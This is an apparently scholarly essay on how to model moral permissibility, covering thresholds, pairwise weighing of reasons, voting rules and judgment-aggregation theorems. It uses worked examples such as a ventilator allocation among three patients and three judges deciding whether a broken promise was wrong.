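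These labels don't depend on who else is on the ward. When patient D arrived with scores of 7, 8 and 3, the Borda count went from a three-way tie to a win for B. With a threshold, D's total of 18 determines only D's label, and the other patients' labels stay the same. The doctors can also announce the threshold in advance, so that a patient with a total of 19 gets the same label in March as in November.

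A classifier can reject every option, which a voting rule can't do. If the threshold is 25, no patient meets the hospital's standard, and what the doctors should do next depends on whether the menu is complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prominent view requires the menu to cover everything the agent could do. The hospital's menu leaves out keeping the ventilator idle and lending it to another hospital, so the doctors should consider those options next. If the menu were complete, the result would mean that the doctors will act wrongly whatever they do. Philosophers disagree about whether such dilemmas are possible, and anyone who thinks they are impossible should conclude that the threshold is too high.

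A threshold of 12 leaves the doctors with three permissible recipients and one ventilator. They could draw lots, go by order of arrival or hold a vote. They could also raise the threshold until only one patient remained, but if they did this for every decision, they would be choosing the patient with the highest total.

### Standing by when you could keep a promise

Kamm's café case is harder for a classifier because standing by is permissible when the only alternative is to save the child and be burned, but impermissible when keeping your promise to a friend is a third option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns illustrative weights of 100 units to saving the child, 25 to keeping the promise and 500 to avoiding the burns.

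In the encyclopedia's version with two options, you haven't made a promise, so a classifier could distinguish the two situations by checking whether standing by breaks one. To isolate the effect of the available options, suppose that you have made the promise in both situations, but in one of them a fallen tree blocks the only road to the café. If you stand by, the same things happen in both: the child dies, your friend waits in vain and you escape the burns. Yet standing by seems permissible when the tree blocks the road and impermissible when it doesn't. A classifier whose input describes only standing by gets the same input in both situations, so it must return the same label for both, whatever its formula, threshold or training data.

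The modeller could add a feature that records whether you were able to keep the promise. But that feature describes the menu M, so the label becomes L(x, M). The options that L labels permissible on M form a subset of M, and a function that picks a subset of every menu is a choice rule. Once the ballots are fixed, a voting rule has the same form, except that it must pick at least one option from every menu.

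The classifier that Conitzer and colleagues propose could judge each action on its own or compare it with the alternatives. They describe classifying an action by its own features, but their features for a self-driving car include the expected number of deaths for each course of action. If the program uses all of these figures to label one action, it is comparing options.

### Thresholds that move with the menu

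A simple way to take the menu into account is to set the threshold relative to the best available option, as satisficing utilitarianism does with its 80 per cent rule. If the hospital applies the same percentage to its totals, the threshold is 80 per cent of B's 21, or 16.8, so A and B are permissible and C is not. If B is no longer available, the best total is A's 18, the threshold falls to 14.4, and C becomes permissible with 15.

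In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Daniel Muñoz argues that no such threshold is adequate, whether fixed or moving. (Supererogation means doing good beyond the call of duty.) He uses a case from Joe Horton in which two people are trapped in a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one of them by holding open a small gap, or save both by holding open a larger one. Holding open either gap will crush both your arms. Most of us would say that you may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, and that you may save both. But it seems wrong to save only one, since you could save the other without any further sacrifice.

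Saving one person is better than saving nobody, so if doing nothing is above the threshold, saving one must be above it too. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the impermissible option ranks between the two permissible ones.

Muñoz shows that we can't always classify options correctly by giving each one a range of scores and calling it wrong only if its whole range lies below the range of some alternative. The method works for Horton's case: if doing nothing has the range 1 to 11, saving one has exactly 5 and saving two has exactly 10, then only saving one is wrong. But it fails when we combine Horton's case with Kamm's, so that you can keep a promise, do nothing, save one or save two. Keeping the promise should rule out doing nothing, and saving two should rule out saving one, but in every other pair both options should be permissible. Let p be the bottom of the range for keeping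 the promise and q the bottom of the range for saving two. Doing nothing then lies wholly below p, and saving one lies wholly below q. If p is at least as high as q, saving one also lies wholly below keeping the promise, so it is wrong to save one rather than keep the promise. If q is higher than p, doing nothing also lies wholly below saving two, so you must give up your arms to save two.

Any threshold on a scale from worse to better implies that every permissible option is better than every impermissible one. Many philosophers accept this principle, and some keep it by giving up an intuition about Horton's case. Horton denies that doing nothing is permissible if you are willing to make the sacrifice. Douglas Portmore denies that there is more moral reason to save one person than to save none. Muñoz rejects the principle instead. His response seems the least problematic, because Portmore's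 is hard to accept and Horton's makes your duty depend on how generous you are. A modeller who puts a threshold on a single measure of goodness has to accept Horton's response, Portmore's, or something equally awkward.

### Comparing options in pairs

A model can also compare options with each other rather than with a threshold. Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Monist Pairwise Permissibility, an option is permissible if and only if no alternative has weightier reasons in its favour. An option is required when it is the only permissible one. For example, if you have two job offers, you may stay in your present job if neither offer has weightier reasons in its favour than staying does.

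This is a demanding standard. You could give any money you spend on yourself to some of the world's poorest people instead, and the philosopher Stephen White objects that the principle would require you to justify every such purchase against their suffering.

The principle explains why standing by is wrong in the café case if the weight of a reason can change with the alternative. Standing by beats the rescue by 500 units to 100. But it loses to the café by 0 to 25, because you escape the burns there too, and losing to one alternative is enough to make it impermissible.

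For the ventilator, the result depends on what "outweigh" means. If the reasons with the higher total outweigh the others, only B is permissible. If we count reasons instead, each patient in the cycle loses one comparison, so no option is pairwise permissible. This is worse than an election with no winner, because the doctors would act wrongly by giving the ventilator to anybody, which is hard to believe when all three patients have a good claim to it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only permissible option. Counting reasons is therefore a poor way to decide what is permissible, since it permits either one option or none unless some votes are tied.

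Comparing options by their totals can't produce a cycle, but using weights that depend on which alternative an option is compared with can, even when the weights accurately measure the strength of the reasons. Replacing the count with more accurate weights is therefore not enough to guarantee that at least one option is classified as permissible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects to giving each reason a single weight. If the reason to avoid severe burns weighs 500 and the reason to save a child weighs 100, the principle implies that you must stand by when the rescue is the only alternative. Someone who accepts the burns to save the child would then be acting wrongly.

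Changing the numbers won't solve the problem. With single weights, both options are permissible only if their reasons are exactly tied, and the smallest change breaks a tie. If the child were holding a small dog, which you would also save, you would have slightly more reason to attempt the rescue, but you still wouldn't have to. Exact ties must also be rare, whereas people usually have many permissible options. Right now you could probably go on reading, wash the dishes or get some exercise without doing anything wrong.

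The philosopher Ruth Chang has suggested that reasons can be "on a par", meaning that neither is weightier but they aren't exactly equal. Small improvements don't usually break parity. If a career in philosophy and a career in law are on a par, they remain so when the philosophy job pays another $100 a year. Parity accounts for many ordinary choices, but it doesn't help with the fire, because saving the child is plainly better than standing by. If that makes the reasons for the rescue weightier, standing by is still impermissible. Chris Tucker argues in *Parity, moral options, and the weights of reasons* that parity resolves only one of two paradoxes about single weights, and that resolving both requires a second weight.

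### Two weights for each reason

Tucker develops this proposal in *The Weight of Reasons* (2025), using a distinction from Joshua Gert. A reason's *justifying weight* is how good it is at making an option permissible. Its *requiring weight* is how good it is at making the alternatives impermissible, and so making the option required.

To measure the two weights, Tucker considers a choice between going out for dinner and spending the money on feeding hungry children. You may presumably go out even if the money would feed five children, but you are not required to go out even if it would feed only one. Your enjoyment of the meal therefore seems to have at least five times as much justifying weight as requiring weight.

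Let J(x, y) be the total justifying weight of the reasons for x over y, and let R(y, x) be the total requiring weight of the reasons for y over x. Option x is permissible exactly when

J(x, y) ≥ R(y, x) for every alternative y.

*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns Tucker's theory into a formal model and gives his weights for the café case. Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and no requiring weight. Both weights are 100 for saving the child and 25 for keeping the promise.

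| Option | Alternative | Justifying weight for the option | Requiring weight for the alternative | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | Stand by | 25 | 0 | Yes |
| Café | Rescue | 525 | 100 | Yes |
| Rescue | Stand by | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Rescue | Café | 100 | 25 | Yes |
| Stand by | Rescue | 500 | 100 | Yes |
| Stand by | Café | 0 | 25 | No |

The café has a justifying weight of 525 against the rescue because going there keeps the promise and avoids the burns. Going to the café and saving the child are each permissible, but standing by is not. If the tree blocks the road, the café is no longer compared with the other options, and standing by becomes permissible.

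Muñoz reaches a similar result for the collapsing building by combining reasons with *prerogatives*, which can make an option permissible without counting in its favour. In his example, the reasons have strengths of 1 for doing nothing, 5 for saving one and 10 for saving two. You also have a prerogative of strength 10 not to sacrifice your arms, which protects only doing nothing. An option is impermissible if the reasons for some alternative are stronger than the option's own reasons and prerogatives combined. Saving one is therefore impermissible, since its total of 5 is less than the 10 for saving two, while doing nothing is permissible because its total is 11.

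Adding the two numbers and returning to a threshold does not always classify the options correctly. The sums are 11, 5 and 10, and a threshold of 8 gives the right labels when you can save both people. When you can't, saving one becomes permissible, but its sum is still 5 and the highest sum is still 11, so neither a fixed threshold nor one set as a percentage of the highest sum can produce this change.

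Using two weights complicates the model. An option-by-option classifier applies one test to each option, while this method applies one to each ordered pair of options, so three options need 6 tests and ten need 90. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum objects that reasons with more justifying than requiring weight would let people switch between options arbitrarily. Gert and Tucker have both replied, and arbitrary switching seems a smaller problem than condemning people for rescuing a child.

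The revised test can still reject every option. Yu and colleagues prove that at least one option is permissible if all the reasons are of one type, every reason has at least as much justifying as requiring weight, and each option's weights are the same against every alternative. The option with the highest requiring weight, R, has a justifying weight of at least R, and no alternative has a requiring weight above R, so that option passes every test. In the café case, avoiding the burns counts against the rescue but not against the café, so the proof doesn't apply, although two options happen to pass.

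The proof doesn't apply to the hospital's count of reasons either, because a reason that favours A over B may not favour A over C. If each reason has a justifying and a requiring weight of 1, a patient who loses by 2 to 1 has a justifying weight of 1 against a requiring weight of 2, so the cycle still makes all three patients impermissible. If we raise the justifying weight of each reason to 2, the loser has 2 against 2, so A, B and C are all permissible. Patient D is not, because D is worse than B on every reason and has a justifying weight of 0 against a requiring weight of 3. These labels seem right, but they depend on the ratio between the two weights. At 1.9 to 1, no patient is permissible, so the modeller has to defend the ratio just as they would have to defend a threshold.

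### Ballots that classify

In *approval voting*, each voter approves as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. Each ballot classifies the options into two groups, and the count combines these classifications into a choice. When the voters are reasons, the modeller has to decide how high a patient must score on a reason to get its approval.

| Score needed for approval | Approvals for A | Approvals for B | Approvals for C | Winner |
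|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | A and B tie |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Three-way tie |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A and B tie |

There are several ties here but no cycles. A cycle is impossible if every ballot has only two levels, so that each voter is indifferent among the options they approve and among the ones they don't. Suppose that n(x) voters approve x, n(y) approve y and b approve both. Then n(x) − b voters approve x but not y, and these are the voters who rank x above y. Similarly, n(y) − b voters rank y above x. So x beats y by pairwise majority exactly when n(x) is greater than n(y). If A beats B and B beats C, then A has more approvals than C, so C can't beat A.

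Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rules that accept every possible ranking, including rankings with three or more levels. On two-level ballots with at least three voters, approval voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions, including independence, since the difference between n(x) and n(y) depends only on how the voters compare x with y.

Some moral reasons have only two levels. An option either breaks a promise or doesn't, and a patient has either consented to treatment or not. If all the reasons in a model are like this, giving each one vote amounts to approval voting, which can't produce cycles.

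Urgency, benefit and waiting time have more than two levels, so approvals discard some of the differences between patients. If approval requires a score of 6, patient D gets two approvals, for urgency and benefit, and ties with B. The doctors would then have to draw lots between B and D even though B is better on every reason.

The choice of cut-off matters even more if each reason can have its own. Suppose a patient needs 9 for approval on urgency, 9 on benefit and 5 on waiting time. A then wins with two approvals to one each for B and C. If the cut-offs are 9, 5 and 6, C wins by the same margin. If they are all 6, B wins. The patients' scores are the same in each case, so the doctors can use cut-offs to remove the cycle only if they have some reason for choosing them besides wanting a winner.

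Approval ballots can also be used to label options as permissible or impermissible instead of picking a winner, as in the collective threshold rules of Dong and colleagues. If approval requires a score of 5, each patient is approved on two of the three reasons. A rule that requires approval on half of the reasons then accepts every patient, while a rule that requires approval on all three accepts none.

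### Removing options before a vote

A model can also combine the two methods by screening, which means removing the options labelled impermissible and then choosing among the rest. If the hospital rejects any patient who scores below 4 on any reason, it removes C, whose urgency is 2. This breaks the cycle, and A beats B by 2 to 1.

But the screen has done more than remove an unsuitable patient. A lost to C in the original comparisons and wins only because C is no longer there. Setting a minimum for a different reason produces a different winner:

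| Minimum score | Patient removed | Winner of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for urgency | C | A, by 2 to 1 over B |
| 5 for benefit | A | B, by 2 to 1 over C |
| 5 for waiting time | B | C, by 2 to 1 over A |

Each time, the patient who wins is the one the removed patient would have beaten, so whoever chooses the screen can choose who gets the ventilator. If the doctors raise the general minimum even slightly, from 4 to 5, they reject all three patients, because A scores 4 for benefit and B scores 4 for waiting time.

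The screen matters less when the majorities don't form a cycle. A Condorcet winner still wins pairwise majority voting after the screen removes some of the other options. Similarly, when the scores are added up, B has the highest total whether or not C is available, so a screen can change the result only by removing B.

A screen needs a justification other than producing a neat result in the vote. A minimum for urgency might be defensible if a patient who scores below 4 would recover without a ventilator. It would then remove C because C doesn't need the treatment. A minimum for waiting time is much harder to defend, because it would be odd to refuse somebody a ventilator for having only just arrived. Patient D has a strong claim on urgency and benefit, but scores 3 for waiting time and would fail the general minimum of 4.

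A minimum also lets one reason rule out an option by itself, which it can't do in the vote. A patient who scored 3 for urgency and 10 for both benefit and waiting time would have a total of 23, more than B, but the screen would reject them for urgency alone. This is appropriate for a prohibition on torture, which is supposed to hold however convenient torture would be. For most of the reasons that doctors weigh, it seems better to let a low score count against the patient in the vote.

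A screen can use pairwise comparisons instead of minimum scores. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented custody case. A judge can give custody to the father, who has the closer bond with the child, or to the mother, who lives in a better school district. The bond has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3, and the school district has 6 and 2. An option is permissible if its justifying weight is at least as high as the other option's requiring weight. Both options pass, since 7 is at least 2 and 6 is at least 3. The model then chooses the option with the larger margin, which is the father, because his margin is 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother's is 6 − 3 = 3.

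If one parent asks for shared custody, the judge has a third option. Yu and colleagues give its advantage, cooperation between the parents, a justifying weight of 1 and a requiring weight of 4. Compared with shared custody, the father's option has a requiring weight of 3 and the mother's has 2, so shared custody, with its justifying weight of 1, fails both tests. The father's and mother's options each have a justifying weight of 5, which exceeds shared custody's requiring weight of 4, so both remain permissible and the judge chooses between them as before. Yu and colleagues stress that the numbers are only illustrative, and they don't claim that Tucker's ethical theory applies to law.

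A label that depends on which other options are available can become wrong when those options change. If the hospital requires each option to reach at least 80 per cent of the best total, it first removes C. If B's family then declines the ventilator, C becomes permissible. A program that had deleted C from the list would give the ventilator to A without a vote, even though C would beat A by 2 to 1. The hospital therefore has to repeat the screen whenever an option becomes unavailable.

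Screening can also do harm if the model discards the ranking of the removed options. In Horton's case, a screen based on Muñoz's labels removes saving one person and leaves doing nothing and saving both. If the user refuses to save both, perhaps because one of them is an enemy, the only option left is to do nothing, and somebody dies whom the removed option would have saved. If the model keeps the original ranking, a user who won't save both can still see that saving one is better than saving nobody.

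## Voting on reasons and voting on verdicts

So far, each voter has either ranked the options or labelled each one. The members of a court or an ethics committee usually form a view about each reason as well as a verdict. The group must then choose whether to vote on the reasons or on the verdict, and the two votes can give opposite results.

### Three judges and one promise

Suppose that Dana didn't help her neighbour move house, and three judges have to decide whether she acted wrongly. They agree that she did if and only if she had promised to help and her promise was valid. (It would be invalid if, for example, somebody had forced her to make it.)

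| | Dana promised | The promise was valid | Dana acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judge 3 thinks Dana only said she might come, but that a promise in those circumstances would have been valid. Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because two of the three judges accept each premise and two reject the conclusion that follows from them.

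This invented case has the same structure as a breach-of-contract example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Moen writes in *Collectivizing Public Reason* that Poisson had already recognized the problem in 1837. The philosopher Philip Pettit named it the *discursive dilemma*, because the group must choose between following its members' judgements and being consistent.

The judges condemn Dana if they vote on the premises but clear her if they vote on the conclusion. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, notes that much of the legal literature on the problem is about when a court should use each method. The main argument for voting on the premises is that a court has to justify its verdict. If the judges vote only on the conclusion, they can't give a collective reason for clearing Dana, since most of them think she promised and most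 think the promise was valid. A reason-based model also needs premises to justify its verdict.

However, a vote on the premises can overrule a unanimous verdict. Moen imagines three regions of Belgium that all want to share a currency with neighbouring countries. One region expects lower transaction costs, another expects better control of inflation, and the third expects lower interest rates. Each rejects the other two reasons, though all agree that any one would be enough. Every reason loses by 2 to 1, so if the regions vote on the premises, they reject a currency that they all want. Hedden, in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, gives the opposite case, in which a conclusion needs all three premises and each third of the population accepts a different two. Each premise wins by 2 to 1, so the group accepts a conclusion that all its members reject.

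Overruling the Belgian regions may not be a mistake. If the majority is right about each reason, then the currency has none of the expected benefits, and the regions agree only because each has made a different error. Moen points out that influential theories of public justification don't require people to support a decision for the same reason, so the Belgians could report that their reasons differ. But he thinks groups should look for collective reasons through discussion, because this gives their members an incentive to share information.

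Whoever writes the list of premises also has some control over the result, because dividing a premise can change the verdict, just as dividing "benefit" can change who gets the ventilator. Suppose all three judges agree that Dana promised, and that her promise was valid if and only if she made it freely and her neighbour had not released her from it. Judge 1 accepts both conditions, judge 2 accepts only the first, and judge 3 accepts only the second. If they vote on whether the promise was valid, they clear Dana by 2 to 1. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by 2 to 1 and Dana is found guilty.

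### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule, whether majority voting or another, can avoid the problem if it meets three conditions. Their theorem applies to groups of two or more people who judge at least two basic propositions P and Q, the compound proposition "P and Q", and its negation. In Dana's case, P is "Dana promised" and Q is "the promise was valid", so "P and Q" amounts to "Dana acted wrongly".

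Each person's judgements must be *complete* (for every proposition, the person accepts it or its negation), *consistent* (the person never accepts both) and *deductively closed* (the person accepts whatever follows from the propositions they accept). A rule takes everyone's judgements and returns the group's. The first two conditions on the rule are universal domain and anonymity, as in May's theorem on majority rule, but applied to these sets of judgements instead of votes between two options. The third is *systematicity*, which means that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition. In symbols, there is a function f from {0, 1}ⁿ to {0, 1} such that the group accepts φ exactly when f(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1, where δᵢ(φ) is 1 if member i accepts φ and 0 otherwise.

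No rule that meets all three conditions always returns group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

Dana's case is enough to prove this for three judges. By anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the negation of "P and Q". If two judges are enough for acceptance, the group accepts all three propositions, which cannot all be true. If two are not enough, the group doesn't accept the negation, so by completeness it must accept "P and Q", although only one judge does. By deductive closure it must then accept P, which contradicts the assumption that two judges are not enough, since only two accept P.

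The theorem resembles Arrow's theorem about rankings, though List and Pettit show that neither is a straightforward corollary of the other.

Systematicity is the easiest condition to give up in a reason-based model. It requires the group to decide whether Dana acted wrongly without considering its view of the promise, which is odd if the verdict is supposed to depend on the reasons. Voting on the premises breaks systematicity, since the group's verdict depends on what its members think about other propositions. Voting only on the conclusion leaves the group's judgements incomplete, because the group takes no position on P or Q.

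### Majority verdicts and undecided groups

A group can also avoid contradicting itself by declaring itself undecided when its members disagree. In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) tested when people prefer this to adopting the answer with the most votes (the plurality principle). Under the alternative they tested, the compatibility principle, the group never accepts a claim that any member rejects, and never rejects a claim that any member accepts.

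The researchers recruited 400 US residents online in the spring of 2015. Each participant read six stories about a committee of ten. In one story, a virologist says that Mexican flu is a threatening pandemic, so the government should stock up on medicines. Some journalists report that the virologist has a financial interest in the companies that make the medicines, but his employer denies it. Six committee members believe the employer and four believe the journalists. Participants had to say whether the committee should conclude that the government should stock up, or declare itself undecided and postpone the decision.

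Each participant saw either only votes of 6 to 4 or only votes of 9 to 1. In three of each person's six stories, the conclusion would harm somebody, for example by banning a football player for three games. Some participants read no added framing, while others read a reminder of the consequences, a statement that every member would have to defend the decision, or a statement that all the members would share responsibility for a mistake.

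Of all the answers, 64 per cent followed the plurality principle. Its lead was statistically significant in 11 of the 16 experimental conditions, and participants did not significantly prefer an undecided committee in any of them. They were less willing to follow the larger side when the conclusion would harm somebody (59 per cent, against 68 per cent when it would not). They were also less willing when the vote was close. Awad and colleagues report 58 per cent for votes of 6 to 4 and 64 per cent for votes of 9 to 1. At least one of the figures is probably a misprint, since two groups of similar size with these results could not average 64 per cent.

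The framing had no significant effect. This is evidence against one of the main arguments for the compatibility principle, that every member can comfortably defend the result. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may also dislike defending indecision. After a vote of 6 to 4, a majority verdict leaves four members defending a conclusion they opposed, whereas an undecided committee leaves all ten defending an outcome that nobody voted for. The majority verdict causes less total discomfort if defending indecision is more than 40 per cent as unpleasant as defending a conclusion one opposed.

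The experiment doesn't show whether people would rather vote on premises or on conclusions, because both methods give the same answer in stories like the one about flu. Being undecided also had fairly mild consequences, since the committee could postpone its decision, which a hospital with one ventilator and three patients can't do.

### When the majority is likely to be right

If a label can be correct or incorrect, Condorcet's jury theorem is another argument for letting the majority choose it. When three independent judges are each right with probability p, the probability that at least two of them are right is

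p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability p = 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. With 101 judges, this rises to about 0.98. But if p is 0.4, the probability is only 0.352 with three judges, and a majority of 101 is almost always wrong. Horn (2025) points out in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy* that Condorcet's jury theorem also requires the voters to be sincere and unbiased.

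Dependence between the judges can remove the benefit of adding more of them. If two judges copy the third, the majority is right only as often as the third judge, 60 per cent of the time, and a thousand copiers would do no better. Shared influences can be worse than copying. Suppose that judges are right 80 per cent of the time on half of all moral questions, but only 40 per cent of the time on the other half, where their common upbringing misleads them. Each judge is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. A majority of three judges who answer each question separately is right 62.4 per cent of the time. But the majority of a very large group is right on nearly all of the first half and wrong on nearly all of the second, so it is right about 50 per cent of the time, less often than a single judge.

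The theorem also helps to compare the two ways of judging Dana. Suppose that three judges are each right about each premise with probability 0.6, and that all of these judgements are independent. The chance that they reach the correct verdict depends on what is true:

| What is true | Vote on the premises | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 42% | 30% |
| Exactly one premise | 77% | 85% |
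| Neither premise | 88% | 93% |

Voting on the premises is more likely to reveal that Dana acted wrongly if she did, and voting on the conclusion is more likely to clear her if she didn't. Three judges who think that condemning an innocent person is much worse than clearing a guilty one may therefore prefer to vote on the conclusion. In a very large group, the vote on the premises is almost certain to be right in all three cases, but the vote on the conclusion almost always clears Dana even when she is guilty, because a judge must then be right about both premises to condemn her, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

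A modeller can rarely check whether these assumptions hold for moral questions. An answer key would make it easy to distinguish judges with an accuracy of 0.6 from judges with an accuracy of 0.4. Without one, their votes can look the same, because in both cases about 60 per cent of the judges take one side and 40 per cent take the other. The theorem shows that competent judges are more reliable together, but it is not evidence that a given group of judges is competent.

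Horn's more basic objection is that elections should satisfy what people want, and that there is no correct policy, independent of their wishes, for a majority to discover. If he is right, p has no meaning in an election. He disputes the theorem's use to justify democracy, not the theorem itself. Equal votes then need a different defence, and Horn cites one from the philosopher Everett Hall, who proposed as an ethical postulate that whatever people freely choose is good and that their choices count equally. The political theorist Hélène Landemore disagrees with this kind of view, and asks why politicians would argue about policies if none were truly better.

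Ronald Dworkin suggested that some questions depend on what people want, such as whether a town should build a sports centre or a road, and that others don't, such as whether capital punishment is appropriate. Most moral questions seem closer to the second kind. Even if Horn is right about elections, breaking a promise isn't permissible just because most people want to break it. So a modeller who uses a majority vote on moral labels needs some evidence that the voters are competent, unless they defend the vote only as fair.

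### When at least one option must be permissible

Majority votes on labels can conflict even if nobody votes on the reasons. Suppose three judges consider which of three patients, A, B and C, may receive the ventilator. The first permits only A, the second only B and the third only C. Each patient gets one vote for "permissible" and two for "impermissible", so the majority rules out all three patients, even though each judge would permit one of them.

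Maniquet and Mongin (2016), in *A theorem on aggregating classifications*, prove a general result about conflicts of this kind. There are at least three categories and at least as many objects as categories. Every person's classification, and the group's, must put at least one object in each category. They consider rules that accept every combination of such classifications and meet two conditions:

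- *Unanimity*: if everyone puts an object in the same category, the group does too.
- *Independence*: the group's category for an object depends only on where each person puts that object.

The only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, which always copy one person's classification.

Moral labels often come in only two categories, permissible and impermissible. Maniquet and Mongin credit the theorem for two categories to Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), and describe it as covering two or more options. But Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues (2023), in *Classification aggregation without unanimity*, show that it fails for exactly two options. If everyone must permit exactly one of the two, an odd number of judges can follow the majority. The theorem does hold for two categories when there are three or more options.

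The reason is easy to see when a rule treats three judges alike and three options alike. When each judge permits a different single option, every option has one approval, so one approval must be enough or the group would permit nothing. When each judge forbids a different single option, every option has two approvals, so two must not be enough or the group would forbid nothing. An option would then lose its permission by going from one approval to two, which is absurd. The group would also still permit nothing if the first judge permitted A and B, the second only A and the third only B, because A and B would have two approvals each and C would have none.

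Replacing unanimity with a weaker condition doesn't help much. Cailloux and colleagues require only that every object can end up in every category. When there are more objects than categories, every independent rule still follows one person, though it may systematically rename the categories. With two labels, it could forbid exactly what that person permits. Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, proves that similar results hold even if the group only has to fill every category with probability close to 1, provided the rule is far from giving each object a fixed label.

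Before applying these theorems to a moral model, we should ask whether every category needs to be filled. People who think moral dilemmas are impossible will insist that at least one option is permissible. But there is usually no reason to insist that at least one is impermissible, since all three patients may be acceptable recipients. Without the second requirement, the problem has a simple solution. If n judges each permit at least one of m options, they give at least n approvals, so some option must get at least n/m approvals. Nine judges who consider three patients can therefore permit every patient with at least three approvals, and they will always permit somebody. The rule is independent, respects unanimity and treats the judges alike, but it can permit a patient whom six of the nine judges consider impermissible.

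If both categories must be filled, the group can give up independence. Cailloux and colleagues describe a rule that treats each complete set of labels as a candidate and elects the one with the most votes, breaking ties by a fixed order. When the three judges each permit a different patient, the three sets of labels tie, and the fixed order might select the set that permits only A. If the judge who permitted only B now permits only C, the set that permits only C wins with two votes. A becomes impermissible, although no judge has changed their label for A.

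Another solution is to use degrees instead of yes-or-no labels. *Fuzzy Classification Aggregation (2024)* shows that weighted averages can satisfy independence, unanimity and non-dictatorship at once. If the three judges have equal weights, each patient is permissible to degree one third. But the hospital still has to decide what degree is high enough, and with a threshold of one half, no patient would be permissible, as before.

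### A choice that keeps its reasons

The judges in Dana's case disagreed about which premises were true, but people can also agree on all the facts and disagree about which reasons matter most. *A Logic for Collective Choice* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) presents a logic for this kind of disagreement. In this logic, a person's reasons form a list in order of priority. The person chooses an option that satisfies the first reason or, if no option does, one that satisfies the second, and so on.

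In their example, three friends want to see a film together. Ann wants a cartoon comedy, or failing that any comedy, or failing that fiction. Kate wants a cartoon that isn't fiction, then a comedy, then fiction. Bill wants fiction, then anything that isn't a cartoon, then any film at all. The cinema is showing *Frozen*, which is a cartoon comedy, *Flipped*, which is a comedy but not a cartoon, and *Gravity*, which is the only one that Jiang and colleagues count as fiction. The numbers show the highest-priority reason on each person's list that each film satisfies:

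| Film | Ann | Kate | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frozen* | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| *Flipped* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *Gravity* | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A *quota rule* selects the films that satisfy the first reason of at least a fixed number of people. If there are none, it selects the films that satisfy the first or second reason of at least that many people, and so on down the lists. A quota of one selects *Frozen* and *Gravity*, a quota of two selects *Frozen*, and a quota of three selects *Flipped*, which nobody likes best or least.

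The rule combines the three lists into one for the group. With a quota of two, the group's list in effect ranks a cartoon comedy first, then any comedy, then any of the three films. The friends can explain that they chose *Frozen* because the group gave priority to cartoon comedies. If the cinema cancels *Frozen*, they can use the same list to choose *Flipped*.

Jiang and colleagues keep counterparts of most of Arrow's conditions. Their quota rules accept every profile, treat people alike (so nobody is a dictator), and, if everyone has the same list, return that list. They replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with *monotonicity*, which requires that if every person ranks an option at least as high in one profile as in another, the group does too. The result is always a ranking, so the hospital's cycle becomes a three-way tie under a quota of two, since each patient comes first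 or second on two of the three ballots. If C then rises above B on the urgency ballot, B comes first or second on only one ballot and falls below A. Every ballot still has A and B in the same order as before, so independence fails.

The logic can't weigh one reason against several others. It ranks an option by the first reason on the list that the option satisfies, and ignores the rest. If someone's list is "save a life, then keep a promise", an option that does both ties with one that only saves a life. The person can fix this by putting "save a life and keep a promise" at the top, but a model with many reasons would need a long list of combinations. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that their language can't express preferences that depend on context, so it would not satisfy holists about reasons.

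### Reasons instead of opinions

Hedden thinks that what a group ought to believe depends on the group's reasons, just as what one person ought to believe depends on that person's reasons. For beliefs, these reasons are evidence. In his view, theorists of group judgement start by wrongly assuming that what a group ought to believe depends on what its members believe.

This view avoids the discursive dilemma if evidence consists only of truths. The majority judges that Dana promised, that the promise was valid, and that she did not act wrongly. Given what the judges agree about promises, at most two of these judgements can be true, so true evidence can't support all three. Lara Buchak and Pettit had argued that the votes are the group's evidence, so a group that follows its evidence can still contradict itself. Hedden replies that a majority can believe something false, and that a false belief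 isn't evidence. His argument also needs the controversial premise that a body of evidence supports only one attitude to each proposition. Without it, the same evidence might permit the group to believe that Dana promised and also permit it to believe that she didn't.

One of his examples shows how a vote can lose information. An urn contains equal numbers of black cubes, white cubes, black balls and white balls. Somebody draws an object at random. One person learns only that it is black, and another learns only that it is a cube, so each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is a black cube. If the group's evidence includes everything its members know, the group should be certain that it is. No rule that uses only their two estimates can establish this, because two people who had both learned only that the object was black would give the same estimates. Similarly, if one judge knows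 that Dana promised and another knows that any promise she made was valid, they need to share what they know before they vote.

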